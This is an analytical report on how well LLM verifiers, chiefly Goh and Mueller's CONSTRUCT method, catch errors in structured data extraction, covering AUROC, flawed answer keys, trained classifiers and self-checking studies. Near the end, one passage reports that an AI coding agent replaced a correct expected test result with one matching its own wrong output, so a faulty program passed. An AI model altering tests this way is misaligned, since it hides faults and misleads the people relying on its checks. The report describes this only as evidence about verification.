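*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies signal detection theory to models that approve or reject recommendations. It separates a model's sensitivity (d′), which is how well it tells flawed recommendations from sound ones, from its criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem it needs before it rejects one. A change in accuracy can come from either.

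For flags, d′ is the z-score of the share of wrong fields flagged minus the z-score of the share of correct fields flagged. The three invented verifiers below all have a d′ of about 2.17, so they are equally good at telling wrong fields from correct ones. They differ only in how readily they flag. The last column applies their rates to GPT-5's personal-data outputs, which have an average of 1.2 wrong fields and 54.8 correct ones:

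| Verifier | Wrong fields flagged | Correct fields flagged | AUROC of the flags | False alarms per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 5% | 0.825 | 2.7 |
| Strict | 85% | 13% | 0.86 | 7.1 |
| Very strict | 95% | 30% | 0.825 | 16.4 |

The strict verifier has a higher AUROC than the lenient one even though both get the same input. A flag has only two values, so its AUROC depends partly on the verifier's threshold for flagging. Beyond a certain point, more strictness lowers the AUROC again. With ratings, an instruction that simply lowers every score by ten points leaves the AUROC unchanged because the order stays the same.

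Experiments on other tasks show that wording can change the threshold substantially. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) had four models judge the safety of the same material under strict and lenient rules. Between 32.0% and 70.5% of verdicts changed, and at least 99% of the changes were in the expected direction, from unsafe to safe. Ambiguous items changed most often, but at least 30% of clear items also changed.

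Longer instructions can have a similar effect. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, the judges' leniency rate fell from 81.3% with a basic prompt to 52.4% with a long prompt that included more context. Accuracy hardly changed, staying between 92.7% and 98.3% across all 60 combinations of prompt, scale and model. Much of the difference between prompts was therefore in how the judges treated doubtful cases.

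Strict wording can also make a judge less accurate. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges with different personas. A strict persona reduced Phi-4-mini's accuracy by 11.91% when the model could reason at length, because it reversed correct verdicts. The effect was close to zero when the model could give only a quick verdict. A lenient persona, told not to penalize minor errors, reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 10.20%, because the model accepted wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. The personas had little effect on the best judges. Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by 0.08% across all six.

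Personas don't seem to improve stated confidence much either. When Dai and Wang told GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster, its efficiency on general-knowledge questions went from 0.94 to 0.93 on the 0–100 scale and from 0.97 to 0.96 on the 0–20 scale. Swapping the labels, so that the lowest number meant certainty, reduced it to 0.91 and 0.94 respectively.

True/false verdicts are more sensitive than ratings to how strict the decision rule is. When Zhang and colleagues changed the rule from conservative to neutral to permissive, ratings were more stable than verdicts in seven of eight settings. So strict wording in CONSTRUCT would probably affect the flags more than the ratings.

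No published experiment tests the effect of "untrustworthy" or "extremely strict" in a prompt for a verifier of structured outputs. CONSTRUCT's ablation is weak evidence that a flag-first prompt can be useful without demanding strictness, because removing the confidence assessment, which makes no such demand, hurt performance more than removing any other call. Some of the strict rules may do more than move the threshold. The instruction never to rate an unverifiable value above 50 changes the order of the fields, because it pushes unsupported values below supported ones. The rule that an empty field is wrong if it should contain something defines a type of error for the verifier, which could improve sensitivity.

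A developer can test a phrase by running the same prompt with and without it on labelled outputs, then comparing d′ instead of the number of errors caught. Suppose the original prompt flags 70% of wrong fields and 5% of correct ones, and the strict version flags 85% of wrong fields. The phrase has improved sensitivity only if the strict version flags fewer than about 13% of correct fields.

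## How well do the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones?

Goh and Mueller tested how well CONSTRUCT finds the errors of five generators on four datasets. Such a test needs an accurate answer key, because if the key is wrong about a field that the generator got right, a verifier that correctly approves the field is scored as having missed an error.

### Why Goh and Mueller rebuilt the answer keys

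Goh and Mueller (2025) compared generators on public datasets and noticed that many apparent errors were mistakes in the answer keys. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, they describe running each dataset through Cleanlab's own software for detecting wrong labels. They concluded that every public dataset they examined was full of errors, but they give only examples, not error rates.

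In a set of messages with personal data, the answer key lists the date of an examination as someone's date of birth. It also lists 40567 as a postcode, although the message only invites the reader to sign up for a course "at 40567". In a set of financial sentences, the key labels "assets" as a financial entity in one sentence about an acquisition but not in another that says nearly the same thing. It also labels Louisiana as a geopolitical entity but Texas as a location. In a set of lease contracts, the key gives "five years" as the end date of one lease.

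Even a few such mistakes in the answer key can lower AUROC a lot when real errors are rare. GPT-5 filled in about 5,600 personal-data fields and got roughly 118 wrong. If the key were wrong for 1% of the fields GPT-5 got right, 55 correct fields would be counted as errors. A perfect verifier would score those 55 like any other correct field, so its AUROC would be (118 × 1 + 55 × 0.5) ÷ 173, or 0.84, instead of 1.

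Goh and Mueller therefore corrected the personal-data set and the financial set. In the financial set, they also dropped five ambiguous fields, such as "Sector", and merged two kinds of place into one. They left out the lease contracts and created two new datasets, one of insurance claims and one of small data tables.

The new answer keys are probably much better, but Goh and Mueller looked for mistakes with the help of leading language models and Cleanlab's software. They were therefore more likely to miss a wrong answer that the models also give. Dropping ambiguous fields also makes the test cleaner than many companies' own schemas.

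The key also still contains some judgement calls. In one insurance claim, a policy starts on September 25, 2024 and is "valid for 1 year". The key gives the expiry date as September 25, 2025, but September 24 would be just as defensible. The five generators each made between 27 and 30 errors in the 120 insurance fields, although their accuracy differs widely on the data tables. Hard claims could explain the similar error counts, but so could conventions in the key that neither a generator nor a verifier can infer from the instructions they share.

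### The datasets, the verifier and the baselines

The four sets are unequal in size, according to Cleanlab's dataset page on Hugging Face. The last column gives the approximate number of documents in which GPT-5 made at least one error.

| Dataset | Documents | Fields per document | Documents GPT-5 got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial news | about 2,120 | 7 | 636 |
| Personal data | 100 | 56 | 54 |
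| Insurance claims | 30 | 4 | 21 |
| Data tables | 100 | 7 (8 in the printed example) | 24 |

An AUROC measured on 30 documents is very imprecise. Suppose a score's true AUROC for GPT-5's outputs is 0.80. By a standard approximation, the measured value could fall anywhere from about 0.6 to nearly 1 on the insurance set, from 0.71 to 0.89 on the personal data and on the tables, and from 0.78 to 0.82 on the financial set. Field-level results use more items, but fields from one document are not independent, so the gain in precision is smaller than the number of fields suggests.

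GPT-4.1-mini was the verifier for both CONSTRUCT and the judges it was compared with. Goh and Mueller chose it because the companies they surveyed preferred it for real-time checks, mainly for its speed and price. They expect CONSTRUCT's scores to improve whenever a developer switches to a better verifier. That is plausible, but they tested only one verifier, a small model that is now old.

For whole documents, the baselines for CONSTRUCT were the generic judge prompt, which covered qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and creativity, and the average log probability of the output tokens, which was available for only three of the five generators. For single fields, the baselines were the generic judge rating every field in one call and the same judge rating each field in a separate call.

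Averaging token probabilities over a whole output is a weak way to use them, because most of the tokens are field names, punctuation and empty values, which the generator gives probabilities near 1. Suppose a personal-data output has 600 tokens, and the generator gave a probability of 0.5 to each of the three tokens in a wrong value and 1 to all the others. The geometric mean for the output is still 0.997. Scoring each value separately and taking the lowest result would have been a stronger baseline.

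### How far CONSTRUCT led

CONSTRUCT's document scores had the highest AUROC in all 20 combinations of generator and dataset, by a margin Goh and Mueller call substantial. The generic judge did moderately well, while token probabilities worked well for some generators and badly for others. CONSTRUCT's field-level scores also beat both versions of the judge, including the one that made a separate call for each field.

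Results on two other measures were similar. CONSTRUCT had the highest precision among the lowest-scored items on every dataset and for every generator, for both documents and fields. In most cases it also had the largest "confidence gap", which is the average score of correct items minus the average score of wrong ones. For the invoice, the gap is 0.985 − 0.095, or 0.89. Methods that spread their scores widely do better on this measure. For example, the stretch that seems to have been applied to Cleanlab's published scores would widen the gap by about 11% without changing the order of any two fields.

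Goh and Mueller present the AUROC values in charts and describe only the ranking in the text. Their only summary figure is in a December 2025 blog post, where they write that the scores detect errors "with 25% greater precision/recall" than the alternatives. They don't explain how they calculated it, and in their March 2026 paper they write "significantly higher" instead. If the figure is a relative increase, it could mean an AUROC of 0.875 for CONSTRUCT against 0.70 for a competitor, or a precision of 50% against 40%. Either would be a large improvement, but the figure is too vague to use for planning.

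The 20 wins are also weaker evidence than 20 independent wins would be, because they reuse the same documents and the same verifier. If CONSTRUCT and the judge were equally good, CONSTRUCT would still win on all four datasets one time in sixteen by luck. But the financial set is large enough to make luck an unlikely explanation for the win there, and the other measures give the same result. So it is fairly safe to conclude that, with GPT-4.1-mini as verifier, CONSTRUCT ranks outputs better than the generic judge does.

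The reason for the lead is much less certain. The lead may come from better wording or from the extra calls, but Goh and Mueller did not test a single call with a good prompt about correctness, or five repetitions of the judge. They also did not test repeated extraction, in which the generator fills in the schema several times and the score is the share of answers that agree. Any of these might have closed much of the gap.

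Goh and Mueller also develop and sell the method, and they don't say whether these four datasets influenced their choice of the five calls. If they did, the method's lead would be smaller on new data than on these four datasets. The code and datasets are public, so an outsider could run the missing comparisons cheaply.

The competing methods' weaker results are also useful, because nobody had a reason to tune those methods. The generic quality prompt is a poor choice for finding extraction errors, and average token probabilities need to be checked for the particular generator before a developer relies on them.

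### Evidence from the page itself

Kumar, who works for the Indian software company Perfios, used GPT-4o to extract values from scanned invoices and a separate program to estimate whether each value was right. The program used measurements of both the document and the model. The invoices came from DocILE, a public collection with 55 types of field. Kumar used 1,072 labelled fields for training and 267 for testing. GPT-4o got 71 of the test fields (26.6%) wrong.

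The design has GPT-4o read each invoice in two ways. In the first, which Kumar calls the Hunter, the prompt names the fields and GPT-4o must fill each one. In the second, the Mapper, GPT-4o goes through the whole document and lists the values it finds. The two readings should produce different errors. If an invoice has no purchase order number, the Hunter may enter some other number because it has to fill the field, while the Mapper will probably list no purchase order number. But the Mapper can miss a value in small print that the Hunter would find because its prompt names the field.

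Both readings also return the words near each value. The program finds these words in the output of OCR (optical character recognition) software, which turns a scanned page into text with positions. It can then measure the distance on the page between the two readings' locations for the value, the sharpness of the image there, and the OCR software's confidence in the words. A trained classifier combines 40 such measurements into one score.

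The table compares the classifier with three simpler scores. The last column is the average error rate among accepted fields as a company accepts more of them, starting with the highest-scored. Lower is better, and accepting fields in random order would give about 0.266.

| Score | AUROC | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.692 | 0.146 |
| Average token probability of the value | 0.705 | 0.145 |
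| Agreement among five extractions | 0.744 | 0.138 |
| Classifier, position and sharpness on the page only | 0.814 | 0.103 |
| Classifier, agreement between the two readings only | 0.828 | 0.102 |
| Classifier, token probabilities only | 0.880 | 0.076 |
| Classifier, OCR measurements only | 0.896 | 0.079 |
| Classifier, everything except the second reading | 0.911 | 0.065 |
| Classifier, everything | 0.928 | 0.043 |

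The test contains only 71 errors, so the first three scores are too close to rank. The classifier's lead over all three is far too large to be chance.

Kumar argues that the lead exists because extraction errors are "document-caused, not model-caused". OCR measurements detect blurred print directly, but asking the model how confident it is will not reveal it.

The table supports this only in part. A classifier using token probabilities and no measurements of the page reached 0.880, and one using only OCR measurements reached 0.896, a difference well within the margin of error. The larger gain is from 0.705 for a plain average of token probabilities to 0.880 for a classifier trained on them. That classifier could use the least likely token and the spread as well as the average. It also had 1,072 labelled examples and the type of each field (date, number or free text). Much of the improvement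 therefore seems to come from training on labelled data, whichever measurements are used.

Kumar treats the two most important measurements as signs of readable print, but they record what share of the OCR text near the value closely resembles the extracted value. A low share could mean that the print is illegible, but it could equally mean that the print is clear and the model extracted the wrong value.

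One of Kumar's headline results can't be right as stated. The paper reports that the 80% of fields with the highest scores were 99.1% accurate, but only 73.4% of all test fields were correct, so even a perfect ranking would give 0.734 ÷ 0.80, or 91.8%. The abstract gives 99.1% as the accuracy of the "top confidence band", which is possible if that band holds at most about 74% of the fields.

The recalibration described in the first section cut the classifier's ECE from 0.199 to 0.034 using isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed accuracy. The classifier kept most of its ranking ability on a new type of document without retraining, with an AUROC of 0.858 on 828 fields from shop receipts.

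Kumar did not test CONSTRUCT. CONSTRUCT's verifier compares the output with the source text but gets no information about the quality of the scan, so Kumar's description of it as a consistency-based method that takes no account of the document is only partly right. The 0.692 in the table is for a single self-rating by the generator, so CONSTRUCT might have done considerably better on these invoices.

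### Inserted errors in résumés

In *Embedding Confidence to Enhance Trust in AI Document Entity Extraction*, MacDonald, Khosravi and colleagues compared a model's stated judgement with the numbers inside the same model. They paired each of 10,000 short résumés of IT workers with ten possible job titles and an empty value, which made 110,000 pairs. A title counted as correct if the résumé contained it. About 85% of the pairs were wrong, and these errors came from the pairing rather than from an extraction model.

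MacDonald and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, each résumé with a proposed title and asked whether the title was correct. In the self-critique condition, the model answered True or False. In the other condition, they ignored its answer and recorded the embeddings of the last three tokens of the prompt. Each embedding is a list of 2,560 numbers that represents a token inside the model. They averaged the three embeddings and trained a classifier to predict from the average whether the title was correct.

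To imitate ordinary use, they then reduced the share of wrong titles in the test to 5%:

| Method | F1 | Correct titles accepted | Wrong titles caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 0.951 | 94.9% | 12.9% |
| Classifier on the last three tokens | 0.975 | 95.2% | 98.8% |
| Accepting everything (calculated here for comparison) | 0.974 | 100% | 0% |

The classifier's F1 of 0.98, the paper's headline result, is a poor guide to how well it separates right titles from wrong ones, because a program that accepts every title scores 0.974. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted titles that are correct and the share of correct titles that are accepted. Few titles are wrong, so failing to catch them barely changes either share.

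The important difference is in the last column. Self-critique caught about one wrong title in eight and rejected about one correct title in twenty. By the earlier formula for flags, its AUROC is ½ × (1 + 0.129 − 0.051), or 0.54, barely better than guessing. The classifier's is 0.97. The smaller sample doesn't explain this result, because catch rates were nearly the same on the full test set, which has thousands of wrong titles (14.4% for self-critique and 97.2% for the classifier).

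The test put self-critique at a disadvantage, though, because the software drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities for True and False. If the model gave True a probability of 0.99 for correct titles and 0.85 for wrong ones, the probabilities would separate them perfectly, but nearly all of the drawn answers would be True. Using the probability itself as the score would have been fairer. The model was also compressed and had only 4 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about how a large verifier would perform.

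### Why inserted errors can mislead

An inserted error is usually easier to find than a natural one. MacDonald and colleagues used wrong titles that appear nowhere in the résumé, so a simple text search might have caught many of them, but they didn't include one for comparison. When a generator makes a mistake, it more often picks something that is in the document but belongs elsewhere. Goh and Mueller describe recurring errors such as confusing one date with another, cutting a value off in the wrong place and overlooking information. MacDonald and colleagues warn that mix-ups between similar values may be harder to detect.

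The cause of a natural error may also mislead the verifier. For example, a layout that makes a delivery date look like the invoice date may mislead both the model that extracts the date and the verifier that checks it. Errors that researchers create by swapping in random values lack this shared cause.

A classifier can also learn patterns that come from how the researchers made the errors. In the résumé data, an empty value was always wrong, so the classifier could learn to reject every one. In Goh and Mueller's dataset of personal data, many fields are correctly empty, and such a classifier would reject them all.

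A later study repeated the comparison with natural errors. Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, had Gemini 3 Flash extract fields from business documents. The small open model Qwen3-VL-4B then looked at the page and answered Y or N for each value. They also trained a classifier on the model's internal numbers at the point where it answered, using about 75,000 labelled fields. AUROC depended heavily on whether the test documents resembled those in the training set:

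| Test documents | The model's own Y/N answer | Classifier on its internal numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Same kinds as in training (15,291 fields) | 0.729 | 0.929 |
| Notices of large shareholdings (6,229 fields) | 0.655 | 0.501 |
| Registrations of foreign agents (501 fields) | 0.607 | 0.799 |

On familiar documents, as in the résumé result, the model's internal numbers contain far more information about errors than its answer does. On the shareholding notices, the classifier did no better than guessing, while the model's plain answer still had some value.

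The marking may explain part of this pattern. Harikrishnan and colleagues counted a value as correct only if it matched the key exactly, ignoring capitalization and spaces. By this standard, Gemini was right on 60% of the fields in the first row. Some of the other 40% probably differed from the key only in format. In one currency field, for example, 688 of 1,263 extracted values had no match in the page's text because Gemini had rewritten them. A classifier trained on thousands of examples can learn which formats a dataset's key accepts. That knowledge doesn't help on a new dataset, and a model that answers without training examples lacks it.

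They also found that labelling a few new documents doesn't always help. They tested this with their main classifier, which has the small model locate each value on the page. On the shareholding notices, further training on 117 labelled fields raised the classifier's AUROC for wrong values from 0.605 to 0.799. On the foreign-agent registrations, further training on 124 labelled fields lowered it from 0.841 to 0.745. Gemini got about 86% of those fields right, so the 124 fields would contain only around 17 errors to learn from.

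### A small trained verifier

In *PromptPort*, Kotte (2026) trained a verifier for a single task, extracting six camera settings, such as the lens and the shutter speed, from short descriptions of photographs. The verifier is DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million parameters, which is small by current standards. It takes a description and a proposed output and returns a probability for each of the six fields. Kotte trained it on almost 249,000 descriptions with known answers.

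Six small open models each proposed an output. The software started from the best model's values, replaced a value if the verifier was much more confident in another model's, and left the field empty if no candidate was convincing. On 37,346 test descriptions, this raised F1 from 0.745 for the best single model to 0.890. Using the answer key to choose the best candidate for every field would have given 0.896, so the verifier achieved about 96% of the possible gain.

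Kotte gives no AUROC, but the results show that the verifier could tell right values from wrong ones. The software replaced 23.4% of the values, and 87.2% of the replacements were correct. When the verifier saw the output without the description, F1 was 0.695, only slightly above the best single model's 0.685 before formatting repairs. The verifier was therefore checking values against the source, not just learning what plausible camera settings look like.

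Goh and Mueller use an untrained verifier partly because, they argue, companies would have to retrain a specialised error detector for each new generator, as new models make different and subtler errors. Kotte trained the verifier on outputs from four of the six models and tested it on outputs from all six. F1 was still 0.884 when the two models left out of training included the strongest. Harikrishnan and colleagues found that their method worked about as well with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the extractor as with Gemini 3 Flash, but had trouble when the documents changed. Neither study went from weak generators to leading ones, though, so Goh and Mueller's concern may still be justified for the best models.

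Kotte measured performance only on camera settings and gave a few worked examples from other areas. A company with one stable form and many past corrections could train such a verifier and run it at very low cost, but a company whose documents change every month would have to keep labelling new ones.

### Asking the model or measuring the evidence

The trained classifiers had AUROCs above 0.92 on familiar documents, much higher than the 0.54 to 0.73 for stated judgements in the studies by Kumar, MacDonald and colleagues and Harikrishnan and colleagues. But each classifier had learned from at least a thousand labelled fields, while the models that gave judgements had no examples, so the comparison largely shows the effect of having labels.

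The studies also used very basic questions. In each one, the model gave a single rating or yes-or-no answer without first arguing against the value or citing evidence for it. CONSTRUCT's lead over the generic judge suggests that better questions and more calls help a good deal. Nobody has yet published a test of CONSTRUCT and a classifier of this kind on the same documents, so we don't know how much of the gap CONSTRUCT would close.

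The simplest check for a developer without labels is to search the source for each extracted value. This would catch 1530.50 in the first section's invoice example and the invented identifier OBJ-000001 in one of the insurance claims, because neither appears in the source. But it would pass "us" as a location and "sex" as a person's sex, because both words are in the text. CONSTRUCT's verifier gave those two fields scores of 0.19 and 0.05. The search would also wrongly flag a correct date that the generator had rewritten as 2024-02-12, unless the software first converted dates to a common format.

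Harikrishnan and colleagues found that such checks add more when the model can locate values accurately. They gave their classifier two extra measurements: how well the OCR text at the located spot matches the value, and how many places on the page contain it. After they trained the small model to locate values well, these measurements raised AUROC from 0.793 to 0.906 on familiar documents. Before that training, the model often pointed to the wrong place, and the gain was only from 0.730 to 0.773.

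On the shareholding notices, a classifier based on text search alone did better than the one that used the model's internal numbers. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepted 87% of the values, of which 84.6% were right, compared with 74% and 81.7% for the other classifier. The notices are printed forms whose values Gemini usually copies word for word, which suits a text search.

When OCR software misreads a digit in a scanned document and the generator copies it, text search accepts the wrong digit, and so does a verifier given only the converted text. Only a check that uses the image, such as a measure of print quality or a second reading of the page, might catch the error.

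## Which errors do verifiers miss, and which correct fields do they flag?

Two verifiers with the same AUROC can miss different errors. To find out which ones a verifier misses, someone has to check its verdicts against the source documents one at a time. This is slow, and few researchers have done it for structured outputs.

### Verdicts that people checked

In *Building and Auditing Chemical Datasets with LLMs*, bin Javaid, Ben Hicham and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of experiments on recycling PET, a plastic used in packaging and textiles. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to extract a record of each experiment from research papers, with fields including the catalyst, the temperature and three masses. The verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, received one record and the full paper, cut into labelled passages. Before accepting or rejecting the record, it had to write a critique of two to five sentences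 citing particular passages. It also proposed a new value, with evidence, for each field it found unsupported.

They tested the verifier on 296 records from 24 papers that had a hand-made answer key. A simple program graded the same records by comparing them with the key. People then checked 112 of the records against the papers, including every record on which the verifier and the program disagreed. (The 233 and the 4 in this table follow from the published totals by subtraction.)

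| Verdicts | Records | Checked by people | People agreed with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier and program disagreed | 51 | 51 | 43 |
| Both objected | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Both accepted | 233 | 49 | 49 |

People agreed with the verifier on 96 of the 112 records, or 85.7%. This understates its accuracy on ordinary records, because the sample contains every disputed one. If the 184 unchecked records were all correct, agreement across the whole set would be about 95%.

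The verifier's objections were less reliable than its approvals. Eight of the twelve records that both the verifier and the program objected to were correct, so at least half of the verifier's 16 mistakes were false alarms. Misses are harder to estimate. People found no errors in the 49 jointly accepted records they checked, but a sample of that size could contain no errors even if 5% of all jointly accepted records were wrong.

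People also reviewed 120 of the verifier's proposed corrections. Fifty-nine fixed a real error, and 4 were wrong. In the other 57, the old and new values were both acceptable, for example because they were two names for the same chemical. Bin Javaid and colleagues therefore count 97% of the proposals as right or harmless, which is a fair way to judge corrections. But if the proposals are treated as flags, nearly half of them landed on a field that needed no attention.

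A Portuguese programme that reimburses people for energy-efficient home improvements provides a larger set of checked verdicts. In *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o extract values from the invoices and certificates that applicants uploaded. Software compared these with the values on the application form, marked matches as needing no verification, and flagged mismatches for a manual check. The values under review here came from people rather than a model.

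The team evaluated about 7,000 of these verifications from 200 applications and judged 88% of them accurate. At 35 verifications per application, about four per application were inaccurate on average. Reviewers could skip the manual check in 76% of cases because the result was either right or obviously wrong, as with a misplaced digit.

Marques and colleagues use "false positive" for an error the system missed and "false negative" for a false alarm. When they call the false-positive rate negligible, they mean that the system rarely missed an error, not that it rarely raised a false alarm.

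False alarms caused more trouble in practice than missed errors. The team prioritized avoiding them when it chose a model, because each one adds manual work. Reviewer productivity rose by about 20%, but some reviewers lost confidence in the tool after minor errors or false alarms. A missed error could lead to an unjustified payment.

In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) planted 39 errors in a table that a person had extracted from ten documents on planning policy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 2 of them. It had suggested 53 changes to the original table, of which a reviewer thought 12 might add value. The task was unusually broad, because each prompt covered five documents and all their entries in the table. The model also dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better.

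### Evidence in several places

A verifier can reject a correct value because it is given too little of the source. Achkar, Gollub and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews*, extracted details such as search terms and numbers of studies from tens of thousands of published reviews. For each value, their generator, Qwen3-32B, had to copy a supporting passage word for word. Software checked that the passage occurred in the document, allowing for small scanning errors. A second model, MiniCheck, then judged whether the passage supported the value. If either check failed, the software deleted the value. The generator then tried once more to fill the empty fields, and the new values went through the same checks.

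Achkar and colleagues compared the results with the original documents for 60 reviews: 20 with most fields filled, 20 with some filled and 20 with almost none. In the partly filled group, the generator had often found the right information and the checks had removed it. This happened mainly when the information was spread over several sentences or needed slight rewording. Suppose a review states that a database search found 1,240 studies and, a paragraph later, that reference lists added 60. A total of 1,300 is correct, but neither sentence supports it alone. Achkar and colleagues don't count the correct values lost this way, a loss they accepted because they preferred gaps to wrong values.

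The chemistry verifier read the whole paper, so it could combine passages, but it still had to calculate some masses. Chemists often state one mass in the methods section and then list only ratios in a table. If the text gives 5 g of PET and the table gives four parts solvent to one part PET, the solvent weighs 20 g, a number that may appear nowhere in the paper. Across all 3,942 records, the verifier proposed 508 changes to the catalyst's mass and 327 to the solvent's, more than for any other field. Bin Javaid and colleagues suggest that the generator read the ratios correctly but miscalculated the masses. Some of these proposals are probably unnecessary, given the 57 harmless ones in the reviewed sample.

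Ordinary code can catch some errors of this kind with less compute than a verifier. For example, a chemical reaction's yield can't exceed the share of material converted, and 28 of the 1,423 records with both numbers broke this rule. Similarly, an invoice's line items and tax must add up to its total.

### Empty fields and unclear definitions

A verifier can confirm a value by finding one passage that supports it. Confirming that a field should be empty takes as much work as the original extraction, because the verifier has to establish that no passage anywhere in the document supplies a value. A correctly empty field also has no supporting passage to quote. In the sample document from Goh and Mueller's personal-data set, 52 of the 56 fields are correctly empty, so a rule requiring a quotation for every field could apply to only four.

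When a generator fills a field that should be empty, the error is easier to notice because the invented value is there to check. But the document may still score too high to be reviewed. In the insurance claim about a customer who slipped in a shop, CONSTRUCT scored the invented insured object 0.25 but the whole document 0.64, so a company that reviewed only documents below 0.5 would have missed the error.

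The verifier seems to have detected the error but still reported too much confidence in the whole document, as with the data-table output that scored 0.418. If Goh and Mueller's formulas hold, both flag-first calls must have flagged the object.

An empty field in a finished dataset is also ambiguous. In Achkar and colleagues' corpus, it can mean that the review didn't report the information, that the generator overlooked it, or that the checks deleted it. Most of the nearly empty records they examined were corrections or supplementary files with nothing to extract. A developer who records the reason for each deletion can tell these cases apart later.

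Missing information can cause false alarms too. In a mock-up of a funding report, the power of a solar installation is given as 3 kW on the application form and in the official notice but is missing from the invoice. The system flags the value for a manual check, although nothing contradicts it. A third verdict, "not stated", would let reviewers treat such cases differently from real conflicts.

Unclear definitions can cause both misses and false alarms. CONSTRUCT gave the direction "NE Northeast" a score of 0.75, even though the verifier's explanation describes the value as redundant and invalid. The answer key has "Northeast", but the source text contains "NE Northeast". The dataset's instructions are only to extract each type of personal information that occurs in the text, and they don't specify whether the full phrase is acceptable. By contrast, the instructions for the financial dataset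 define every field and give examples.

Goh and Mueller found the same problem in an original answer key. A message about physical therapy contains an instruction to complete a process "using 3115476202224400". The key lists this number as a credit card number, but Goh and Mueller think it is more likely a reference code. A verifier would also have to guess, and the key writer's choice of label would determine whether that guess counts as a miss.

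A field's type partly indicates how much interpretation it needs. In *Who Fails Where?* (Li, Deslandes and colleagues, 2026), GPT-OSS-20B extracted 185 fields from each of 49 ultrasound reports. It got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, but only 80.0% of free-text fields and 77.3% of categories. The harder fields required it to understand negated findings and match doctors' wording to a fixed list of terms. Telling the model which seven fields mattered most raised average accuracy only from 87.0% to 88.8%, with no stable gain on those seven. These are a generator's errors, but a verifier has to make the same interpretations, and telling it to be careful may not help much either.

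### Right values in the wrong place

A record can be wrong even if every value in it occurs in the source. Chemistry papers often describe a series of experiments with the same catalyst and solvent but different temperatures and times. If a generator combines the temperature of one experiment with the yield of another, searching the paper for each value won't reveal the error. The verifier has to check that all the values belong to the same experiment.

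In the chemistry study, the verifier handled mixed-up experiments better than the program, which compared each record with the closest match in the key and tolerated small differences. But in a similar task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlooked text that Stewart-Evans and colleagues had moved to the wrong row or column of their table. The moved text did come from the documents, so a reader who checked only that would also have accepted it.

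Nested fields make such errors harder to find, because CONSTRUCT's verifier judges each block as a whole. It could check most of the values in a long block, miss a swapped date and still approve the whole block.

The chemistry verifier also couldn't detect experiments that the generator had left out, because it was given only one extracted record at a time. Finding them requires asking a separate question about the whole document, such as how many experiments it reports.

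### Misreadings that both models share

When a verifier marks a value as supported, it means only that the text the verifier received supports it. For the chemistry dataset, software removed all charts and figures before either model received the paper. In the Portuguese programme, blurry scans made the system less accurate, and about 10% of the uploaded documents were in formats it couldn't process. The software listed every excluded file for reviewers, so they knew to check those by hand. An unreadable passage in an otherwise normal file is more dangerous because reviewers get no notice of it.

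Models can also share a misreading when the text is clear. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examines AI agents that wrote engineering programs and then tested them. In one task, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material property and used the same misinterpretation to calculate the test's expected results, so the wrong program passed. In another task, the agent replaced a correct expected result with one that matched its incorrect output.

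On an invoice, a model might read 03/04/2024 as March 4 when the supplier means April 3. If the same model checks the date, it will probably make the same mistake.

### Can a model check its own output?

The main argument for using a verifier is that checking a value can be easier than finding it. A generator has to search a document for the total, while a verifier that is shown a total can go straight to the relevant line. Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, found some evidence for this at the software company Box. A model extracted fields such as the parties and the expiry date from commercial contracts. A grader model received the same input and the extracted values, scored each value and corrected those it considered wrong.

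| | Extractor matched the key | Grader matched the key | Grader matched the extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 73.3% | 80.5% | 86.3% |
| Hard cases | 61.1% | 76.6% | 78.4% |

The grader's values were more accurate, especially in hard cases. It changed 13.7% of all values and raised accuracy by a net 7.2 percentage points, so at most 3.3% of all values went from right to wrong.

But the grader also missed many errors. It agreed with the extractor on 86.3% of values, and both can have been right on at most 73.3%. It therefore approved a wrong value at least 13% of the time, which accounts for about half of the extractor's errors. Han and Jalagam also don't specify which model did the grading. If it was stronger than the extractor, part of the gain came from using a stronger model rather than from checking being easier than extracting.

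*VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons why a model may find errors in its own work. As a verifier, it can concentrate on one claim, look up a specific passage, or compare several attempts that disagree. These advantages depend on giving the model a different task, so a second call that repeats the original question offers few of them.

Self-checks also seem to miss many errors, though the errors they flag are usually real. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten AI agents on computer tasks. When an agent's check signalled an error, it was right 92.65% of the time on average, but many wrong solutions passed.

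Evidence against self-checking comes from a comparison of 37 models on nine sets of problems. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured how much a verifier improves results if the generator keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time, and a verifier accepts 95% of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones. Then 88% of the accepted answers are correct (0.76 ÷ (0.76 + 0.10)), a gain of 8 percentage points. If the verifier accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to less than 3 points.

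Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the verifier came from a different model family. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the generator's, the more wrong answers it accepted. This may be partly because some models already check their work as they write, which leaves less for a second check to find. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their answers, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

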